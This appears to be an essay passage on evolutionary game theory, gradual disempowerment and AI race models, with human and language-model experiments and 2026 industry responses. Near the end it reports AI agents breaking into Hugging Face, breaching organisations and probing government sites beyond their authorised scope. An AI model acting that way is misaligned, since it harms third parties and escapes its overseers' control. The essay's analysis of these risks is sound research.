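If *x* is the share of honest agents, an honest agent earns 3*x* on average and a cheat earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. The cheat always earns 1 + *x* more, so honest agents disappear. As they do, the average payoff falls steadily from 3 to 1. The final state is evolutionarily stable, because a lone honest agent among cheats earns 0 while they earn about 1. Selection has left every agent worse off than at the start, and no agent can do better by changing alone.

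Most trade isn't like this, partly because partners meet again. Suppose some agents deal honestly with a partner until it cheats them, and cheat it from then on. If there is always more than an even chance of another deal, always cheating these agents works out worse than dealing honestly with them. Repeated dealing can therefore keep agents honest, but a population of agents that always cheat is also stable.

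The payoffs in such a game also go to the players, who may not be the people we are worried about. Shops that undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, since they would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but their customers benefit when they fail to cooperate. AI systems might instead cooperate with each other, earn high payoffs and stay in that state indefinitely while people outside the game lose land, income or influence. Anyone who argues that AI systems will learn to cooperate therefore also has to show that people would benefit.

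### The stag hunt and the invasion barrier

Repeated trading has the structure of another standard game, the *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, each earns 4. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare earns 0, and a hunter who chases a hare earns 3 whatever the other does.

If *p* is the share of the population that goes alone, a cooperator finds a willing partner with chance 1 − *p* and earns 4(1 − *p*) on average. Going alone earns 3. Cooperation therefore does better only while *p* is below one quarter, and the replicator equation becomes

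dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (4p − 1).

If 20% of the population goes alone, cooperators earn 3.2 and the population returns to full cooperation. If 30% goes alone, cooperators earn 2.8 and gradually stop cooperating until none are left.

The *invasion barrier* of cooperation is the share of newcomers below which the population returns to cooperating. Here it is one quarter, the point at which the two strategies tie. Going alone is also evolutionarily stable, with a barrier of three quarters. Cooperation is therefore much easier to upset, even though it gives everyone a payoff of 4 rather than 3.

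A strategy counts as evolutionarily stable as long as its barrier is above zero, whether the barrier is 25% or 0.01%. The proof covers only small invasions, but a single company may run a large share of all the agents in a market. Suppose the barrier is 25%, and a company that supplies 30% of the agents releases a faulty update that makes them all go alone. The population is immediately past the barrier, and the other 70% now do better by going alone too. The company also loses, since its agents' payoff falls from 4 to 3. That loss would deter a company that understood what the update would do, but it wouldn't prevent a mistake.

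The size of the barrier depends on the payoffs and on who meets whom. If succeeding together paid 12 instead of 4, cooperation would survive until three quarters of the population went alone. Even a few cooperators can spread through a population of loners if more than three quarters of their meetings are with each other. A good equilibrium can therefore begin in one part of a market, even if well-behaved systems scattered at random would fail.

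None of these stability concepts measures damage. An invasion barrier describes only whether newcomers take over. A population could absorb a 1% invasion and return exactly to its old mix of strategies after the newcomers had done something irreversible. Bengio's lone builder could likewise cause irreversible harm without displacing anybody.

### The case for mutualism

Optimists answer that selection often leads species into relationships that benefit both sides. Richards and colleagues add that extinction needs a specific cause. They write that one species exterminates another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. In 2023 they concluded that none of these applied to AI, because people supply its energy, chips and networks, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on human choices.

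They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere, which is believed to have contributed to a mass extinction of three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

The example does rebut the idea that intelligence decides who survives, but it offers less reassurance that mutual dependence protects species. The plants weren't hostile, didn't hunt and belonged to the same ecosystem as the animals, yet their growth changed the conditions that other species needed. A population of AI systems could do harm in the same way by spreading data centres and power stations across the land.

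Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to recognise that it needs people, much as people need oxygen-producing plants, and to preserve them. This argument applies to a single far-sighted decision-maker, but selection has no foresight. If each system gains today by using slightly more of what people need, then under the replicator equation the systems that do so will grow as a share of the population, even if all of them suffer later. Similarly, people have depleted fisheries they knew they depended on.

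Boudry says that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, that viruses often become less lethal over time, and that arms races rarely end with one side's permanent victory. The usual explanation for the first two is that parasites and viruses need living hosts to spread. A virus that kills too quickly has fewer chances to infect others, so milder variants may leave more copies.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting that conflict with feral AI would have to end in extermination, but they support little more than that. A host population can survive a disease that kills a third of its members. The record is also biased towards survival, because the relationships biologists can study today are the ones in which neither side has wiped out the other. The mechanism also stops working when the parasite can live without that host.

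Mutualism has the same limit, and it can fail while people are still useful to AI systems or the companies that run them, if something else does the job for less. Suppose a person needs 15 an hour to live and a machine that does the same work costs 100. Employers have good reason to pay the person enough to live on. If the machine's cost falls to 10, the person's work is as useful as before, but no employer will pay more than 10 for it. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

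Richards and colleagues accept such an exception. They write that a superintelligent AI might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data-centre construction were all fully automated. They expect this to take a long time, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people can intervene at each major step. They therefore disagree with the pessimists mostly about whether people would intervene.

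### Competition without a villain

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, questioned the assumption that evolution tends towards worthwhile forms of life. Bostrom imagined uploads, human minds running as software, in economic competition. Uploads that spend time on play, humour or love lose ground to those that only work. Some replace parts of their own minds with purchased modules that do particular tasks better, and this may continue until nothing conscious is left. The economy keeps growing and technology keeps improving, but no one is left to enjoy them. Human pleasures survived because they came with traits that helped people reproduce, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that this connection would last. He argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome.

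*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a similar story about companies in a "multipolar" world, where several powers exist and none is dominant. Competing firms sell software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. The mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside.

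People receive plenty of cheap goods, so harm to consumers is hard to prove in court. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

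Critch retells the story twice, first with engineers automated before managers and then with banks and regulators that adapt. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules attract the companies and grow, while strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending hardly changes in either version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever participants carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant behaves similarly. A member who wanders off comes back, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay away. If AI competition works like this, correcting or closing one company would leave the process intact, and the invasion barrier would protect the bad outcome from reformers.

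The weak point of the story is that it is hard to see why companies would keep producing until their shareholders suffocate if each company's AI does what its shareholders want. Keeping people alive would also cost a rich economy very little. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while a competitor spends a twentieth of its potential growth on people and grows by 9.5%. The competitor's size relative to the first company would take about 152 years to halve, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law that makes both companies pay for keeping people alive.

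But feeding people may hold companies back much less than consulting them does. If waiting for human approval cuts a company's growth from 10% to 5% a year, then after 15 years it will be about half the size of a rival that started equal and didn't wait. A board in that position might tell its AI system to stop asking, while wishing that every other board would keep asking. Critch's story is most plausible if human control slows companies down, and much less plausible if they gain only by letting people starve, because then the competitive pressure would be weak and the owners would object.

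### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which favours keeping people alive, educated and fairly content even where nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

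In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and their customers can pay for it because they do useful work too. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers. The economy might grow quickly while people control a shrinking share of it, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machine industries outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

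Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States that get most of their revenue from oil need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, which gives some idea of what happens when this dependence weakens. A government that taxed AI companies and ran automated police would need even less from its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture bears on Boudry's parasites. They describe ideas and practices as variants that compete for human hosts. Some spread because they help their hosts, as recipes and currency do, while others exploit human weaknesses. An ideology that ruined the community that held it usually vanished too, which limited the harm it could do. That limit no longer applies if AI systems can create, spread and act on an ideology, because it can then outlast its human hosts.

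Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem without removing it. If the state taxed AI profits to give everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state. Owning shares may be a poor substitute for labour as well. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs.

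This account doesn't require a misaligned system or a hostile person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent or defining event behind it. That makes the risk hard to detect and estimate. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a personal estimate, not derived from a model, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, in addition to the other risks.

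Labour's share of income barely changed over a century of mechanisation, which is some evidence against any simple claim that automation makes workers unimportant. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others, whereas AI might take over the new tasks too. The main factual question is whether AI can do so in nearly all work, and the past stability of labour's share can't answer it. Good wages while automation advances wouldn't answer it either, because Kulveit and colleagues also describe a path in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

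### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they change, because Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a related account of accumulating harms, include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or influence organise, and governments and opposing movements respond to them. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

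This is a good objection to reading gradual disempowerment as a forecast. It is somewhat unfair to the argument, which includes reasons why voting, strikes, regulation and revolt would each weaken. Strikes, for example, lose their force when employers can replace the strikers. Neither side measures how strong resistance would be. It would have to come while employers and governments still need the people who resist, and nobody has shown how long that period would last.

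Jedlička expects conflict, and he doesn't claim that resistance makes the future safe. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before the technology arrives. One of his examples is a bank run. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. This is much like a stag hunt. Leaving money in the bank pays as long as most others do the same, but a rumour can lead so many to withdraw that it no longer does. Expectations about AI might similarly break a cooperative arrangement between countries or companies before any AI system does. They might also help people escape a bad equilibrium if enough of them come to expect the others to act.

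### Why there may be no resting point

Competition may not reach a stable state. Suppose there are three kinds of trading agent: trusting agents deal with anyone, cheats exploit them, and checkers spend resources inspecting every partner. Cheats spread among trusting agents, and checkers then displace the cheats. Once cheats are rare, trusting agents do better than checkers because they don't spend resources on inspection, and the cycle begins again.

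Finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't show that a population will approach it. Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest model of this. If a win adds as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts, then under the replicator equation the shares of the population playing each move circle around an even mix forever. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the swings grow until one move or another has nearly disappeared. If a loss subtracts less, the population settles at the even mix. The even mix is a Nash equilibrium in all three cases, but the population approaches it only in the last.

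For people living with such a cycle, the worst conditions may matter more than the average. A market that is safe for nine years and overrun by cheats in the tenth has a good average, but the tenth year could still do permanent harm. Similarly, in Boudry's arms races, each side can hold the advantage for a while even if neither wins for good. If there were a 1% chance each year that a temporary lead caused an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40%.

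The payoffs may also change while the population is adjusting to them. Suppose new technology raises the reward for going alone in the stag hunt from 3 to 3.8. The invasion barrier of cooperation then falls from 25% to 5%. A population in which 10% go alone was moving back toward full cooperation before the change, but moves away from it afterwards, even if no newcomers arrive. If the reward rises above 4, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

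Laws and customs have to keep up with changes of this sort. Suppose that technology moves 10 steps ahead each year and institutions then close a fifth of the gap. The gap before each year's correction grows until it levels off at 50 steps. If technology moves twice as fast, the gap levels off at 100 steps, and if the pace keeps increasing, the gap keeps growing. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this in culture, where practices that took centuries to balance competing interests could disappear quickly, and where people would have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas.

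AI systems also change the environment that shapes their successors. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their commercial models to keep the personality from appearing. Without those adjustments, the population of models might not stay in its current state.

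## Races between AI developers in models and experiments

When companies race to build AI, the players are the developers, and selection acts on their conduct. If one laboratory skips a safety test, ships first and prospers, others are likely to skip the test too. The habit spreads by imitation, even if no AI system copies itself. Because such races have few players and fairly clear moves, researchers can model them as games, solve them and pay volunteers to play them.

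### When only the first AI counts

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, which every team values at 0.

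A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To avoid being overtaken, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead allows full safety.

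More teams make the race more dangerous because the strongest team usually has a smaller lead over the second. If μ and *e* are both 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The most surprising result is that teams can be safer when they know nobody's capability, including their own, and so can't tell whether the race is close. When μ and *e* are both 1, two such teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. If μ is 4, they take full precautions, while two informed teams would still run a risk of about 23%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* therefore treats this as an information hazard, a danger that comes from spreading true information. The dangerous information here is about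 capability, so the result doesn't imply that developers should hide their safety work from each other.

The teams in this game choose once and can't respond to later events. The draft paper *IAEA Solution* (2022) contrasts its approach with static models like this one, which have known endpoints. It describes when a leader can share some of its technology with a laggard in return for restraint, even where paying the laggard wouldn't work. Sometimes this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

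### Early and late races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers react to each other over many rounds. In each round, a developer either works safely, at a cost, or works unsafely and *s* times as fast. The developers share a benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first collects a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability *p*, and one that does so only some of the time faces a proportionally lower probability. An inspector may also catch a developer working unsafely, and the developer then earns nothing that round.

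Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate more successful ones. Some always work safely, some never do, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

Whether developers work safely depends heavily on how long the race lasts. Suppose there is a prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, a 60% chance of disaster from unsafe work and no inspections, and that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If the race takes 100 rounds, two developers who always work safely earn an average of 51 per round each. A developer who works unsafely against a safe rival can expect 61, even allowing for disasters, so each has a strong incentive to switch. If both switch, each can expect only 31, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing per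 round. The unsafe developer then earns about 0.97 per round against a safe rival, slightly less than the 1 that two safe developers each earn, so safe work prevails.

For short races with a large prize, Han and colleagues derived two boundaries for *p*. Two unsafe developers do *s*(1 − *p*) times as well as two safe ones, so both would do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safe conduct spreads only above a higher boundary, 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival, while two developers of the same type split it. Averaged over the two types of rival, an unsafe developer's share is therefore three times a safe one's.

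When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the boundaries are at a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Between them, regulation helps, because developers work unsafely even though all of them would do better if all worked safely. Above 78%, developers work safely for fear of disaster, so rules are redundant. Below 33%, according to Han and colleagues, rules do harm, because developers earn more by taking the risk. Additional competitors widen the middle region. The same calculation for five developers puts its upper boundary at about 94%.

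In long races where disaster is fairly unlikely, developers may instead work safely even though they would all earn more by going faster. Han and colleagues suggest monitoring them less to encourage risk-taking.

That advice depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also tried spreading the damage among everyone in the race, but their model includes nobody outside it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and unsafe work is again 1.5 times as fast. If all the developers work unsafely, each one's expected earnings rise by a fifth. But if a disaster costs the public more than one developer would have earned in a safe race, the public's expected loss is larger than that developer's gain. The region where rules do harm in this model is therefore a poor guide to dangers that could kill people outside the race.

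### Is recklessness a robust result?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the payoffs include everyone's survival. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, all the players suffer a catastrophe. Because the risk depends entirely on the least careful player, a more careful one weakens its competitive position without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, and the player who values winning most determines how careful they can be.

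Polborn concluded that a high degree of recklessness is a robust feature of such races when a small advantage in strength is likely to decide the winner. In his worked example, the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Suppose the keener of two players values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If a 2% advantage in strength raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to only 51.5%, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7%. If the same advantage raises the chance of winning to 64%, the chance of catastrophe is 42%. In the second case, both players would be far better off if neither developed the technology.

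"Robust" is a little too strong. If the keenest player fears catastrophe a thousand times as much as it values winning, the 7% falls to less than a tenth of one percent. Polborn argues more generally that a sufficiently decisive contest can overcome any given fear of catastrophe, however great. Whether the contest to build AI is that decisive depends on markets and military power. A company that finishes a few months behind the winner may still have plenty of customers.

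The models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Han and colleagues, additional teams increase it. In Polborn's model, risk is highest with two competitors, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, slightly loosening its own restrictions is less likely to turn a player's loss into a win, while a catastrophe would be just as bad. In the example with the 42% risk, having five players would lower it to 32%.

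A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In their model, splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of that critical size the market is. It is therefore not safe to recommend fewer competitors without knowing which model fits.

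Standard investment theory recommends waiting when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating development while acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which a country that waits risks letting the other move first.

### People in the race

Models of AI races assume that players respond to payoffs in particular ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond. Volunteers were paired online, and each was asked to run a company. In every round, a player advanced one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2 or 2.4 depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development.

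The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Only a winner who had developed unsafely could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

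Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected people to develop more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their behavior. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both risk levels, and the difference between the groups was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

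At a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation higher. The researchers added this low-risk group after seeing how the first participants behaved, which weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69% of the low-risk group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

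The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players responded to their rivals. A player who had developed safely in one round had about 80% higher odds of switching to unsafe development in the next if the rival had just done so.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had developed safely, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of unsafe development. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, players in front were, if anything, more likely to develop unsafely again. This may simply be because people who often develop unsafely tend to get in front. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't establish causes.

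The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round, so someone playing alone might have chosen it too. The results show how people behave in a race, but not how much of their unsafe conduct the race caused.

### The equilibria of the experimental game

If *m* is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs for players who never change their conduct are as follows.

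| Own conduct | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *m*) | 68 × (1 − *m*) |

When *m* is below about 52%, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. Between 52% and 92%, the best choice is to do the same as the rival, so there are two equilibria, one where everyone develops safely and one where everyone develops unsafely, as in a stag hunt. Above 92%, safe development is always better. The 2026 forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the usual description of the race, but in this small game, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the risk.

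To interpret what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safely and the other unsafely. They then simulated a population whose members imitate successful strategies. When imitation strongly favoured higher payoffs, the unsafe strategy dominated at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts unsafely at 60%, and the copier that starts safely at 90%.

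Unconditional safety is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels, because a rival can develop unsafely once, then safely for the rest of the game, and win by half a step at very little risk. Conditional safety succeeds at 90% because, against an unsafe opponent, the player who began safely stays half a step behind, never wins and so never faces the setback. This protection is specific to the model, since a developer that lost a real race could still be harmed by a catastrophe that somebody else's AI caused.

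The simulation also had to become much noisier to resemble the volunteers. With strong imitation, it predicted almost entirely unsafe development at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, while the volunteers' rate of unsafe development stayed between 56% and 64% at all three levels. It fitted their choices best when imitation depended only weakly on payoffs and players often switched at random. The model can reproduce the direction of the results, but it doesn't explain much of what any particular person chose.

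### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the simulation with strong imitation as a benchmark. In that simulation, the dominant strategy shifts from always unsafe when the maximum risk is 0.10 to conditionally safe when it is 0.90. The table shows the percentage of choices that were unsafe, with the human figures starting from the second round.

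| Player | Maximum risk 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary benchmark | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, though far less abruptly than the benchmark. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk level. Claude Opus 5 came closest to an abrupt switch, since it almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average rate of unsafe development over the first five rounds was 33%, which suggests it was already playing safely at the middle level, where the benchmark rate is still 98%.

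GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but averages don't show how much the players differed. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every game Claude Opus 5 played followed one of two. If competing companies all took strategic advice from one such model, they might change course together, much as a faulty update could push a whole market past its invasion barrier.

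The models also largely did what their instructions suggested. Pham and colleagues changed their description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, which raised unsafe development by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. A model's caution in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave for a reckless employer.

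It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The larger models may do better, but we can't assume they chose their moves by calculating the consequences.

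Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but the results do little to settle the theoretical dispute about the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano developed unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87% of the time, with no steady trend in either model. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

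### What developers did in 2026

Real developers have much more at stake than £2, and some have openly made their restraint depend on their competitors. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a developer's lead limits how careful it can be without losing the race.

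Later in the year, developers did slow down. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic (August 2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

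On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow its progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

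In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

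Altman's pledge to do what a rival had offered to do looks like conditional safety, but he matched a promise, whereas the conditional players in the games copy conduct they have observed. Nobody can yet tell whether the reciprocity extends to actions that require a large sacrifice.

The pauses and the shelved release are better evidence because they delayed the developers' work. They count against the most extreme version of Polborn's race, in which the slightest advantage is so decisive that nobody holds back. But they don't show that developers will sacrifice much for the public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents involving their own models, and a company that releases an agent it can't control risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Han and colleagues' developers also work safely when the private risk is high enough. A self-interested company might therefore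 have made the same decision as a public-spirited one.

The public record also overrepresents caution, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to disclose that they shortened a test. Even a complete record would cover only a handful of developers over a few months, and there would be no similar industry without competition to compare them with.

A more informative test has started, because OpenAI's competitors haven't paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, shortly before OpenAI's pause became public, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. If falling behind drives developers to take risks, OpenAI should find its pause harder to maintain with each competing release. By 7 October the pause had lasted about two weeks, which is too short to tell whether this is happening.

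## How one person or one system could be enough

Only a handful of companies took part in the pauses of 2026, but Bengio's worry about a single person applies to everyone with access to a dangerous system, and nobody has a list of those people. Each of them may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but in a large group the chance that at least one of them will is much higher.

Let *n* be the number of actors who could each attempt something catastrophic, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in a year is then

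1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

If 10,000 actors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, and every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success that year is about 63%. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance is about 1%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured how many such actors there are for AI, how likely each is to try, or how likely an attempt is to succeed.

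When the risk is small, it is close to n × p × q, so halving any of the three roughly halves the risk. Halving one has less effect when the risk is high. For example, if successful attempts would otherwise average five a year, the risk is over 99%, and halving the number of actors only lowers it to 92%.

The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If a 1% success rate means that every attacker has a separate 1% chance, the risk over a century in the example is 63%. But if it means we are 99% sure the world's defences stop everyone, and think there is a 1% chance that they stop no one, the risk over a century is only 1%, because defences that work against the first attacker also work against the rest. Attempts can also cluster, such as when a widely reported attack gives other people the idea, or when a flaw in a popular AI model's safeguards gives thousands of users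 the same opportunity in the same week.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists to keep the method secret, Szilard would have had to tell them about it, and somebody would have rediscovered it anyway. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

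Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

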